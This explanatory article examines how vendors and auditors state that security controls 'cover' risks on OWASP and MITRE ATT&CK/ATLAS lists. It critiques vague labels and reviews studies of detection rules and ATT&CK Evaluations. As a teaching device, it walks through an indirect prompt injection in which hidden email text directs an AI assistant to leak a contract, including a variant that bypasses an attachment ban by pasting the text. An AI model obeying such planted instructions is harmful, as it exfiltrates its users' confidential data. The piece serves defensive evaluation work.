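# Graded claims of how fully a safety control addresses a risk

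## What a coverage claim says and leaves out

A coverage claim is a statement that a safety or security control addresses a risk listed in a threat framework. A control, which AI labs usually call a safeguard, is anything meant to reduce a risk, such as a filter, a permission check or a person who must approve an action. A threat framework is a published catalogue of threats or attack methods that people compare controls against. Some coverage claims include a grade, such as "fully" or "partially". Others have only a verb, such as "detects", "mitigates" or "prevents", or a tick beside the name of the risk.

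Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025) makes a typical coverage claim. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks. In December 2025 it released a list of ten risks to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions. A day later Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, said it "provides mitigation coverage across all 10".

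The company works through four of the ten in a table. For tool misuse, it offers to enforce narrow permissions, authorise every high-impact action and watch for abnormal use. Its offer for identity and privilege abuse is weaker. In the company's example, a customer-support agent reuses an administrator's access token to open restricted personnel data. The company offers to identify excessive permissions, recommend narrower ones and trace what the agent does. As worded, none of these would stop the agent from opening the data, yet further down the page the company writes that its monitoring helps "detect and prevent" the same risk. It gives no success rates or test results for any of these capabilities. It may well have them, since a blog post wouldn't necessarily include such detail, but a reader can safely conclude only that the company sells something it considers relevant to each entry.

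### The lists behind the claims

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, started ATT&CK in 2013 to record how intruders behave inside Windows networks, and most threat frameworks are modelled on it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe an attack at several levels of detail. A tactic is the attacker's reason for acting, such as obtaining login credentials. A technique is a general method of achieving that goal, such as dumping credentials from a machine. A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique, such as targeting LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. A procedure is one concrete way of carrying out the method, such as using PowerShell, Windows' scripting tool, to inject code into LSASS and scrape its memory.

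As of the October release in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part of ATT&CK for company networks held 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. Procedures have no such total. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) present a framework with similar levels. They count 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques but not procedures, which they consider too numerous and too quick to change. This matters for anyone who claims to cover a technique, because a control can recognise the PowerShell procedure every time and still miss an intruder who reads the same memory with another tool.

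ATT&CK is popular enough that *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 417 peer-reviewed papers on it. MITRE also revises it, and the April release split the tactic "Defense Evasion" in two (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), so a claim made in March to cover "Defense Evasion" now names a tactic that no longer exists.

MITRE's counterpart for AI is ATLAS, which began in 2020 as a joint project with Microsoft and others. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, it had 16 tactics by May 2026, and every technique was based on published research or a documented incident. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS is now released monthly and that users can filter mature threats from emerging ones. Its entries include prompt injection, which MITRE's *LLM Prompt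 Injection* defines as malicious input that makes a large language model (LLM) act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions.

OWASP's lists are shorter and flatter. Each has ten entries, and each entry names a kind of failure, describes attack scenarios and recommends mitigations. The list for LLM applications reached its third edition in August 2026, and SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications* gives its entries in order. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list for agents and linked most of its entries to real incidents.

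| No. | LLM applications (August 2026) | Agentic applications (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
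| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Vendors usually cite these entries by code, LLM01 to LLM10 and ASI01 to ASI10. The LLM codes follow rank, and the ranks change. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth in 2025 to third in 2026, and unbounded consumption from tenth to sixth. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs. So "covers LLM06" referred in 2025 to a control on what a model may do, but in 2026 it refers to a control on runaway use and cost.

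A mapping to one of these lists is not an evaluation of the product. MITRE forbids any use of the ATT&CK name that implies its endorsement, and OWASP includes a similar disclaimer in its directory of security products.

### Four questions in one word

The word "mitigated" combines the answers to four questions about a control into a single claim, even though a control can do well on one question and badly on another.

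The first is the claim's scope, meaning which part of the risk it applies to and in which configuration of the product. Trend Micro's *Securing the Future* states that the company's platform "currently addresses nine of these 10 risks" on the 2025 LLM list. This count of entries doesn't show how much of each entry the platform reaches, and an entry like "supply chain risks" is very broad. The entries also differ in weight. OWASP ranks prompt injection first even though it would not make the top ten by raw incident counts. OWASP explains the gap by saying that teams fight prompt injection hard and few clean cases reach the public record.

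Another part of a coverage claim is the action label, which describes what the control does when the threat occurs: record it, detect it, alert someone, block it, contain the damage or help with recovery. OWASP's product directory, *AI Security Landscape*, shows how easily this label is left out. One firm, NeuralTrust, lists a firewall that enforces policies while agents run, a monitoring tool that sends alerts and a scanner that inspects model files. All three carry the same nine agentic codes. (The tenth, for the supply chain, is missing even from the scanner, whose description promises secure model supply chains. Trend Micro's and F5's agentic entries lack it too, so the fault is probably in the directory's form.) A buyer who filters by code will find all three products listed together, with no label to show that they do different things.

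According to Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, OWASP recommends addressing identity and privilege abuse with permissions limited to one task and a fixed time, separate identities for agents, and authorisation of each action. These measures constrain the agent, while the three that Palo Alto Networks lists for the same entry only inform people.

Strength is how often, or against what share of cases, the control does what its action label describes. A filter that blocks one in twenty malicious messages and a filter that blocks nineteen in twenty can both be labeled as blocking malicious messages. Of the four questions, product pages are most likely to leave this one unanswered, perhaps because stating a number would invite people to test it.

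The last element is the evidence for the claim. An evidence grade places this on a scale from the maker's own documentation to independent testing. It differs from an assurance level, which grades how much confidence an assessment supports. Entries in OWASP's directory start as self-assessments that firms submit on a form and OWASP reviews "for accuracy". It is unclear what accuracy could mean for a risk code listed without any explanation. An earlier version of the directory, OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, listed MITRE ATLAS under all ten LLM codes, although ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks and countermeasures and does not itself detect or block anything. Such a tag is accurate if it means only that an entry is related to a risk, but it is useless to a buyer who takes it to mean that the entry reduces the risk.

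Published grades have this problem too. Chang and colleagues rate AI security frameworks on seven dimensions as "Yes", "Partial" or "No". MITRE ATLAS and OWASP each get one "Yes", while Cisco's own framework gets seven. Cisco chose the dimensions, set the threshold for "Partial" and assigned the grades. The grades could still be right, since Cisco designed its framework to fill the gaps it saw in the others.

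### One email filter, three honest labels

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads their email, searches shared files and sends messages. An attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest contract to an outside address. The employee doesn't see the instruction, but the assistant may follow it. In ATLAS, this is indirect prompt injection. MITRE's *Indirect* describes malicious prompts that reach a model through a separate channel, such as text from databases and websites. On OWASP's lists, it falls under both prompt injection and agent goal hijack.

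A vendor, hypothetical like the company, sells a filter that scores each email before the assistant reads it. The filter quarantines high-scoring emails, lets middle-scoring ones through but alerts the security team, and lets the rest through without an alert. It reads the body of an email and ignores attachments. The vendor tests it on 1,000 malicious emails, all with the instruction in the body. The filter quarantines 600, raises an alert on 200 and misses 200.

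The vendor can now write that the product *detects* malicious instructions in email, as it does in 800 cases out of 1,000. Or it can write that the risk is *partially mitigated*, since 600 of the attacks never reached the assistant, though "partially" would have been just as true of 50 or 950. Or it can list the filter in a directory under LLM01 and ASI01 and call both *covered*, because the product contains a working control aimed at each. That would be unremarkable by the real directory's standards. All three labels describe the same facts, and none of them is false.

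The customer needs to know the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the control is working. If attackers hide their instructions in attachments a quarter of the time, and the other attacks resemble the ones in the test, then 750 of every 1,000 real attacks come in the body of an email. The filter quarantines 450 of these, raises an alert on 150 and misses 150. It does not scan the 250 in attachments. So 550 attacks reach the assistant, 400 of them without any warning, even though the product could honestly be labelled as detecting, partially mitigating or covering the risk.

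Some of the 550 may cause no harm, because the assistant may ignore the instructions, and what happens when it obeys depends on what it is allowed to do. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's advice on prompt injection is to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions and to limit in advance what the model can do and where its output can go. A company following this advice might bar the assistant from emailing files to outsiders, which would leave the filter's score unchanged but make the residual risk much smaller.

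The vendor could have written, "In default settings, the filter quarantines 60% of malicious instructions in the body text of emails and raises an alert on a further 20%, in our test of 1,000 messages. It does not read attachments." That gives readers the answers to all four questions in about forty words, so lack of space is a weak reason for using the single word.

### Who makes the claims and who reads them

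Vendors make coverage claims to sell products, AI labs make them when they describe a new model's safeguards, and auditors make them when they report on a client's controls. Vendors also often help write the lists of risks. OWASP (2026) names Palo Alto Networks as a contributor to the latest LLM list, and the list's founder, Steve Wilson, is a senior executive at the security company Exabeam. People who defend systems for a living know the attacks, and the lists would probably be worse without them. But some firms therefore help define the risks and then rate their own coverage of them.

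The readers are buyers choosing a product, insurers pricing a policy and regulators deciding whether a company has done enough, and all of them have reasons not to push for precision. Palo Alto Networks observes that boards already ask how their organisations will prove control over autonomous systems. A security chief would be more comfortable telling a board "covered, ten out of ten" than reporting a 60% quarantine rate with a gap for attachments. Once the chief has signed the contract, the exact figure can only embarrass them. An insurer has to compare many applicants on one form, which is easier with a yes-or-no box. A regulator may prefer a word like "appropriate" because it will still apply when the technology changes.

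A vague claim helps the seller because it is harder to disprove. It can stay unchanged after a product update, a new attack or a new edition of the list of risks, whereas a figure such as "60%" would need another test each time. An auditor who writes that controls "address" a risk also promises less than one who writes that they stop it. A vendor that publishes a 60% figure may lose the sale to a rival that has a worse filter but shows only a tick.

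## Defining which part of the risk is covered

How much of a threat framework a control covers, whether "all", "most" or "52%", depends on what is counted. In ATT&CK, that could be tactics, techniques, sub-techniques or procedures. In October 2022, the detection rules of Splunk, which sells software for searching security logs, reached all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics but only 100 of its 191 techniques, so Splunk could have claimed either 100% or 52% coverage for the same rules.

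These counts come from *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024), a study of endpoint detection products. These products watch laptops and servers for signs of an attack, mostly using rules, which are saved searches over a machine's activity. Rule writers usually tag each rule with the ATT&CK techniques they think it detects. A product "covers" a technique if at least one of its rules is tagged with it.

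### How one rule ticks a whole technique

One rule for Carbon Black, an endpoint product, looks for the Windows tool wevtutil.exe running with a command to clear event logs. The rule is tagged Indicator Removal, ATT&CK's technique for destroying the traces of an intrusion. It would be enough to mark that technique as covered, even though it would miss an intruder who deleted files or cleared the same logs with another tool.

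Techniques are often ticked as covered on the basis of a single rule. In each of the three commercial products that Virkud and colleagues examined, between 10% and 13% of ATT&CK's techniques had exactly one rule. These 19 to 25 techniques made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of those the product covered. Carbon Black had 142 rules for another technique, which also received one tick.

In its guidance, MITRE warns users not to assume that detecting one way of performing a technique is enough to cover it.

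### What four rule sets covered

The researchers took snapshots of four rule sets in October 2022, three from commercial products (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) and one from Sigma, a public collection written by hundreds of volunteers. They compared these with version 11 of ATT&CK and did not count sub-techniques, because the products rarely tagged them. They then repeated the count using only the rules that their makers had scored as high or critical.

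| Rule set | Tagged rules | Techniques covered, of 191 | Coverage | Coverage from high-scoring rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% (by severity) |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% (by risk) |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% (by risk) |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 62% (by criticality) |

Splunk and Elastic lose about half their coverage without their low-risk and medium-risk rules. One of these rules, from Splunk, fires whenever someone runs curl or wget, two common tools for downloading files. Splunk gives the rule a risk score of 1 out of 100, but it is tagged with the technique for bringing attack tools onto a machine, and that tag counts toward coverage as much as any other.

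A risk score combines severity (the damage an attack could do) with confidence (how likely an alert is to be a real attack). Filtering Splunk's rules by confidence alone reduced coverage only to 46%, so unreliable rules don't explain most of the halving. A low-risk rule may still be useful to an analyst who reads it alongside others. The last column of the table is a poor way to rank the products because Carbon Black publishes no risk scores and its 46% is based on severity alone.

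None of the commercial products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques. Three of the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these and found likely reasons for 51, sometimes more than one per technique. The most common reason, which applied to 21 techniques, was that there was no effective way to detect the behaviour. MITRE says this about 14 of them. Other techniques take place where an endpoint product can't monitor them. Of these, 13 target infrastructure other than the user's machine, and 8 happen on outside platforms, as when an attacker studies a company's social media. Another 9 depend on the customer's own applications, so a vendor couldn't write one rule for all customers. A vendor that claimed to cover all 191 techniques would therefore deserve more suspicion than one that claimed to cover half, because it would probably have filled the gaps with rules that trigger constantly.

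### Same behaviour, different labels

A count of techniques is also reliable only if vendors use the labels in the same way. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats (such as a piece of malware, a software flaw or a hacking group) named in the rules of at least two commercial products. For 19 of them, no two products shared any technique label, and the products agreed completely on only one threat.

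Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because a hacking group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. Stronger evidence comes from rules that detect the same event. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules for detecting when someone runs nslookup, a tool for looking up internet addresses, with certain options. Elastic labelled this behaviour as a way of controlling a hijacked machine, while Splunk labelled it as a way of stealing data. Both labels are reasonable, but as a result each product got a tick that the other did not for detecting the same behaviour.

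A member of MITRE's staff told the researchers that such variety might even be healthy. That seems right when a label is there to help an analyst understand an alert. The variety causes trouble only when someone adds up the labels and compares the totals. Automation would not settle which label is correct either. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to label rules and tests it against Splunk's tags, so a perfect score would show only that the tool's labels match Splunk's.

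### What the study can show

The study is good evidence that the percentage of techniques covered is a poor measure of a detection product. It can't show which product catches more attacks, because the researchers read rules and didn't run attacks. A product with no rule for a named piece of malware may well catch it with a general rule. The sample includes only products whose rules outsiders can read, which most leading vendors don't allow, and it leaves out tools that watch network traffic. The rule sets are also four years old. The finding still matters because people use the percentage. At least 19 vendors had advertised with ATT&CK, 12 of them citing MITRE's own product tests, and a firm that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

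No study appears to have fully repeated the comparison between products on newer rules. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) traces how Sigma's and Splunk's rules change over time, but doesn't repeat that comparison. The closest later work covers only Sigma. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) found that 84 of the 329 techniques in their data, about a quarter, rested on a single rule. The 329 must include sub-techniques, since ATT&CK has only 227 top-level techniques, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 151 from 2022. They also left out rules whose logic had never changed, so some of the 84 may have a second rule among those.

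Their main finding is that a rule's scope shrinks while its tag stays the same. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular program or user. Over nine years, Sigma's maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, by the researchers' automated count, and an estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Exclusions lasted about as long even when the rule was the only one for its technique. In November 2021, for example, a maintainer added one more Windows program to the exclusions of a rule that detects programs reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows login process. The change was probably sensible and reduced the rule's coverage only slightly, since an attacker would need special privileges to replace that program. But an attacker with no special privileges could satisfy about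 64% of the exclusions based on file paths just by choosing the right filename.

### The list is a limit too

A control with a perfect score on a threat framework can still miss attacks that the framework doesn't list. MITRE adds behaviour to ATT&CK only after verifying it in real incidents, so new attack methods are missing at first. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that the biggest misconception they encountered was that ATT&CK lists every attack.

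*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. A framework got 1 for a threat if it offered minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. OWASP's list for agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, and MITRE ATLAS reached 52.8%.

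"Coverage" here means a score of 2 or 3. OWASP's list scored 3 on only 28 of the 193 threats, or 14.5%, so the winning figure depends heavily on whether indirect guidance counts. The paper seems to use more than one definition of coverage. Its abstract states that no framework covers a majority of any of the nine threat categories. That can't be true under the same definition, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all the threats must cover more than half of at least one category. The scale also has no zero, so a framework that ignores a threat gets the same 1 as one that mentions it in passing.

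The 193 threats are open to question. A generative AI model proposed about 1,700 candidates, one certified professional reviewed them, and the paper reports no check on whether two scorers would agree. One of the five threats that no framework addresses is "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", a catch-all category that no one could mitigate specifically. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but a vendor that claims to cover all ten entries on OWASP's list, as Palo Alto Networks does, has still said nothing about threats that the list covers only indirectly or omits.

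### A label that states its own limits

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, offer a better model. They recorded 4,047 sessions of an AI agent, many with a planted attack, to test whether records from the kernel, the core of the operating system, help to detect attacks. They compared their attacks with 25 categories from two OWASP lists, the 2025 list for LLM applications and a list of 15 threats to agents. They gave each category one of three labels and a short reason.

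| Label | Meaning | Categories | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represented | At least one kind of attack in the data belongs to the category | 11 | Excessive agency, through injected system commands |
| Partial | The data include only the part that the operating system can see | 3 | Privilege compromise: leaked credentials, but not the misuse of access roles |
| Out of scope | The data include no attack of this kind | 11 | Data and model poisoning, which happens in training and not while the agent runs |

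The definition of "represented" includes a warning that the term is "a claim about presence rather than exhaustive coverage". A reader can see at once what is missing and usually why. King and colleagues also name the version of each list, so the codes will still make sense after the next edition.

The labels describe a collection of attacks, though, so a vendor could not use them unchanged for a product. "Represented" requires only one kind of attack per category. That standard is as low as giving a tick for one rule, although here the weakness is stated, and it would have to be higher for a product. "Out of scope" also covers two different situations. The recordings could not capture some categories, such as attacks that work by deceiving a person. Other categories, such as leaks of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model), are missing only because the researchers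 didn't plant attacks of that kind. A buyer would want to know which situation applies, because a vendor can fix the second with more work.

The paper labels partial categories separately, but its abstract says only that the data span "14 of the 25" categories, which combines the three partial ones with the eleven represented ones. Vendors' summaries will also leave out such limits unless the claim itself includes them.

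### How to write the scope

A vendor, lab or auditor can write the scope of a claim in four steps.

1. Name the list, its version and the level being counted, since both OWASP and MITRE changed their entries in 2026. After ATT&CK's April release, Sigma's maintainers re-tagged their whole rule set.

2. List the sub-cases that the control handles and the ones it doesn't. Describe them at the level at which the control works, for instance "clearing Windows event logs with wevtutil.exe" and not "Indicator Removal". Among the exclusions, separate what the control cannot see from what nobody has tested, and include any programs or users that it ignores by design. If a known sub-case is missing, the entry is partial.

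3. Say whether the claim holds in the default configuration. Carbon Black, for example, supplied many of its rules as watchlists that customers could choose to enable. A rule that is switched off still counts in a table of techniques, but it detects nothing.

4. Say what the customer must supply. A rule that reads records of new processes is useless to a company that doesn't collect them. One Sigma rule watches for programs that tamper with Windows' backup copies, as ransomware does, and it ignores everything in the "Program Files" folders. A comment in the rule tells users to replace that exclusion with the exact applications they run. According to Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, the placeholder has stood for three and a half years, and everyone who installs the rule without reading the comment inherits it.

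People will disagree about what belongs under an entry, so the claim also needs a rule for handling disputes. Two studies of how well collections of network attacks represent ATT&CK's techniques used different rules. *Mind the Gap* (2025) had two language models rate each technique and kept the lower label when the ratings differed. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) used four models and excluded 12 of its 68 techniques because the ratings were split between "indirect" coverage and "none". Keeping the lower label is safer for a product claim. Excluding disputed entries can raise the percentage if they are also removed from the total, and they are often the entries a buyer should ask about.

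For the hypothetical email filter described earlier, the result might read: "OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, August 2026 edition, LLM01 (prompt injection): partial. In its default settings, the filter covers malicious instructions in the body text of incoming email. It does not read attachments or shared files, or check what users type to the assistant. The customer must route all incoming mail through the filter and assign someone to review its alerts."

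## Saying what the control does when the threat occurs

Once a claim specifies which part of a risk it applies to, its verb should describe what the control does when an attack occurs. Six action labels are enough for most controls, but each label needs a test that a control can fail. The examples in the table use the email assistant and filter from earlier.

| Label | What must be true | Example |
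|---|---|---|
| Record | The control saves enough data for someone to reconstruct the event later, where the attacker can't erase it | A log shows that the assistant read the email and then sent a contract to an outside address |
| Detect | The control itself marks the event as suspicious and leaves most harmless events unmarked | The filter gives the email a high score |
| Alert | The mark reaches someone who can respond while a response still helps | The security team gets a message in time to stop the assistant |
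| Block | The attacker's action does not take effect | The filter quarantines the email, so the assistant never reads it |
| Contain | The attack works at first, but its effects stay within a stated limit | The assistant obeys, but it can open the files of only one project |
| Recover | The system returns to a known good state within a stated time | The company deletes false notes that the email planted in the assistant's memory |

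The order follows the course of an attack and doesn't rank controls from worst to best. A control can qualify for a later label without the earlier ones. If the assistant has no way to send anything outside the company, that restriction blocks the theft of the contract without detecting the attempt, so nobody may ever learn of it. One product can also get different labels for different cases. The hypothetical filter got "block" for the emails it quarantined and "alert" for those it reported. For those it missed, it got "record" at most, and only if it logged them.

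Recording is easy to confuse with detecting, because almost every log entry has a tag. In its 2018 rules for testing detection products, which the security company NSFOCUS reproduces, MITRE counted a logged command tagged "Process created" as raw data, because an analyst could see without the tag that a process had started.

Whether an alert comes in time depends on the attack. Ransomware can encrypt a machine in minutes, so Cyber Defense Magazine's *Seeing Through the Vendor Spin* treats a delayed alert as no alert at all. That is too strict as a general rule, because a spy may stay in a network for weeks, and an alert after an hour would still be very useful.

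A claim that a control "contains" a threat needs to state how much was contained. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on exercises in which testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, attacked two organisations. One organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion, but the testers still reached domain-level compromise at both, which usually means control over a whole network's accounts. "Contained" was accurate for the initial intrusion, but a board told only this would probably think the attack had ended there.

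Recovery has a limit of its own, since it can restore systems but can't make a competitor forget a contract.

### Enforced rules and prevented outcomes

"Enforced" and "prevented" are not on the list. "Enforced" describes a rule and "prevented" describes an outcome, and a control can enforce its rule perfectly while the harm still happens.

Suppose the company forbids its assistant from attaching files to messages for outsiders. Ordinary software checks every outgoing message, so manipulating the assistant can't get an attachment through, and none gets through in 1,000 attempts. The attacker then rewrites the hidden instruction to ask the assistant to paste the text of the contract into the message itself, which sends the contract outside the company without breaking any rule.

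Human approval can fail in the same way. Even if a product never lets a payment through without a person's approval, that person may approve a fraudulent one because the assistant described it as routine.

A vendor can say a rule is "enforced" if the check runs on every action the rule names and stops any action that fails. An assessor can establish this by examining the product. To establish "prevented", the assessor would need to know every route to the harm, including routes nobody has thought of yet, so the word is nearly always too strong for a single control. A claim about a narrower outcome, such as "prevents the assistant from sending attachments to outside addresses", can be justified, but it means the same as "blocks" with a stated scope.

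The same test applies to Palo Alto Networks' offer to enforce narrow permissions against tool misuse. How much harm this stops depends on how narrow the permissions are, and the customer usually sets them.

### Scales for kinds of control

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on attacks against AI agents and sorted the 452 safeguards they found into five types:

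- Preventive controls try to stop an attack from getting in, for example by checking where a tool came from.
- Detective controls identify suspicious content or behaviour.
- Containment controls limit the effects of an attack that succeeds, for example by running code in a sandbox, an isolated environment.
- Corrective controls repair what the attacker changed, such as a poisoned memory.
- Recovery controls support the response afterwards, through logs, notifications and the withdrawal of access.

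These types describe what a control is for. "Detective" includes a detector of prompt injection and the tracing of an agent's actions, though tracing alone only records those actions. Permissions appear under two types, as "permission design" among the preventive controls and "least privilege" among the containment ones. That is reasonable, since a permission may prevent or contain depending on the attack, but readers therefore can't infer the action label from the type.

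Truong-Le and colleagues rate effectiveness separately for each pair of an attack and a safeguard that a source explicitly links. The rating is strong, partial or limited if someone tested the safeguard against that attack, and "not evaluated" if nobody did. Of the 660 pairs, 382 were not evaluated, so for those pairs "preventive" describes an intended effect that has not been tested.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that MITRE runs with member companies, uses one scale to describe both what a control does and how well it does it. Its mappings link the security features of products, such as Microsoft's Azure cloud platform, to ATT&CK techniques. For each pair, an analyst decides whether the feature protects, detects or responds, and grades that function as minimal, partial or significant. The grade depends on how much of the technique the feature covers, whether it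 works in real time or only at intervals, and how accurate it is. The Center's *Impact Report* for 2025 lists a newer set of mappings for hardware-based defences.

A buyer learns far more from "Detect: significant; protect: minimal" than from a tick, and the format makes it hard to present an alert as a block. But a "partial" rating could mean the feature misses half the procedures, checks only once an hour or raises many false alarms, and a buyer would deal with each of these differently. The "respond" category also combines containing an attack with removing it.

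Safety engineers rank controls by kind. MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, gives an order of preference for dealing with a hazard. Applied to the email assistant, it would look roughly like this:

1. Eliminate the hazard through the choice of design. The assistant can't send messages at all.
2. Alter the design to reduce the risk. The assistant can send messages only to colleagues.
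3. Add engineered features or devices. A filter quarantines suspicious emails.
4. Provide warning devices. The security team gets an alert.
5. Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Staff learn not to let the assistant read mail from strangers.

The standard advises against relying on the fifth kind alone for the most severe hazards. Measures near the top work even if nobody notices the danger, while those near the bottom need a person to notice it and act correctly. The order also suits security because an attacker, unlike a physical hazard such as a hot pipe, can adapt to a control. An attacker can rewrite an email until it gets past the filter, but no rewriting will give the assistant an ability it doesn't have.

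The list ranks kinds of measures, not individual ones, so a badly designed restriction may still do less good than a well-staffed alert. The measures at the top also reduce usefulness the most. For example, an assistant that can't send email is safer, but it may no longer do the job the company bought it for.

### How the ATT&CK Evaluations grade an alert

MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations are the best-known public test of what endpoint detection products do during an attack. Vendors volunteer their products, and MITRE's staff imitate a known hacking group inside a test network. Each attack has several steps, such as stealing credentials. These are divided into sub-steps, each of which generally corresponds to one ATT&CK technique. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that the attack in a detection test runs to the end without interference.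 In a separate protection test, the product is allowed to stop the attack.

Shen and colleagues describe the detection categories that MITRE used in 2022. The last column below shows which of the six action labels each category would get.

| Category | What the product shows | Action label |
|---|---|---|
| None | No data about the event | None |
| Telemetry | The event happened | Record |
| General | The event is malicious | Alert |
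| Tactic | The event is malicious, and why the attacker did it | Alert |
| Technique | The event is malicious, why the attacker did it, and how | Alert |

The top three categories all get the same action label. They grade how well the product explains an event, which helps the analyst who has to respond. But a product could earn "technique" on every sub-step even if the attacker achieved every goal. The protection tests record only whether the product blocked the attack.

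The categories have changed several times. The first round, in 2018, had six: none, telemetry, indicator of compromise, enrichment, general behaviour and specific behaviour. According to Shen and colleagues, MITRE never mapped the old categories to the new ones. MITRE removed telemetry in 2024. Palo Alto Networks says the reason was that seeing an event doesn't necessarily mean detecting a threat. Under the 2025 definitions, as Sophos restates them, a product that records a sub-step but raises no alert gets "none". An unchanged product could therefore have lost much of its score between 2023 and 2024.

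MITRE also imitates different attackers each time. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), its chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, warned against comparing results across years.

### How a product reaches 100%

The 2023 round had 19 steps, divided into 143 sub-steps. Vendors usually count a step as detected if their product caught at least one of its sub-steps. In an extreme example from Cyber Defense Magazine, a product catches exactly one sub-step in each step. It is counted as detecting all 19 steps, or 100%, but it misses 124 of the 143 sub-steps, or 87%. Marking a whole ATT&CK technique as covered because of one rule is the same shortcut.

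No vendor did that badly, but the magazine describes one, which it doesn't name, that advertised 100% detection after catching 67% of the sub-steps. The article also appears on the website of Cynet, which took part in the test and had an interest in making its rivals look bad.

Shen and colleagues, who are academics, found a similar case and named the vendor. CrowdStrike claimed 100% coverage of the 20 steps in the round that imitated the groups Carbanak and FIN7. Those steps contained 174 sub-steps. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 and recorded the other 152, but raised no alarm for 88 of those. The same test result can therefore be reported as 100% of steps covered, 87% of sub-steps recorded, or 37% of sub-steps (64 of 174) flagged to an analyst.

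Vendors can also reach 100% through a rerun, because MITRE lets them change their settings after the first attempt and try again. In 2023, this raised one vendor's share of sub-steps with an alert from 78% to 98%, according to Cyber Defense Magazine. A rerun has some value because it shows whether a team can close a gap it knows about, and ESET, a security company that takes part, argues that security teams reconfigure their tools all the time. But a real attacker won't wait for a customer to change its settings, so the result from the first attempt is the better figure for customers to ask for.

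Exclusions can also raise a percentage. If a product doesn't run on Linux, MITRE marks the Linux sub-steps as not applicable. Cynet's *Beware misleading claims about the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* complains that rivals count these sub-steps as misses, and argues that they should be left out of both the number caught and the total. Leaving them out is a fair way to measure the product on systems where it runs. But if a buyer has Linux servers, the product would miss everything on them. In the 2022 round, 8 of the 30 products had no Linux support.

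A claim of "100% protection" does not show how early the product blocked each attack. The 2023 protection test consisted of 13 attacks with 129 steps in total, and an attack counted as prevented if the product blocked it at any point. A product that let fourteen steps through and blocked the fifteenth would get the same full credit as one that blocked the first step. If a product did block the first step, the test would not show how it would have handled the rest.

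Shen and colleagues show that a "block" result can hide how late a product acted. In two of the 2022 tests, 21 of 22 products blocked the attack. The first attack began with a malicious Word document, and most products stopped it when someone opened the file. In the second, the attacker logged in with stolen credentials, then downloaded and ran malware. Only half of the products stopped the attack when the malware ran and contacted the attacker's server. The rest stopped it only once the malware was collecting information about the system. All 21 received a "block" result, but "contain" would describe the slower ones better, provided someone could say what the attacker had already taken.

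### The cost of detecting everything

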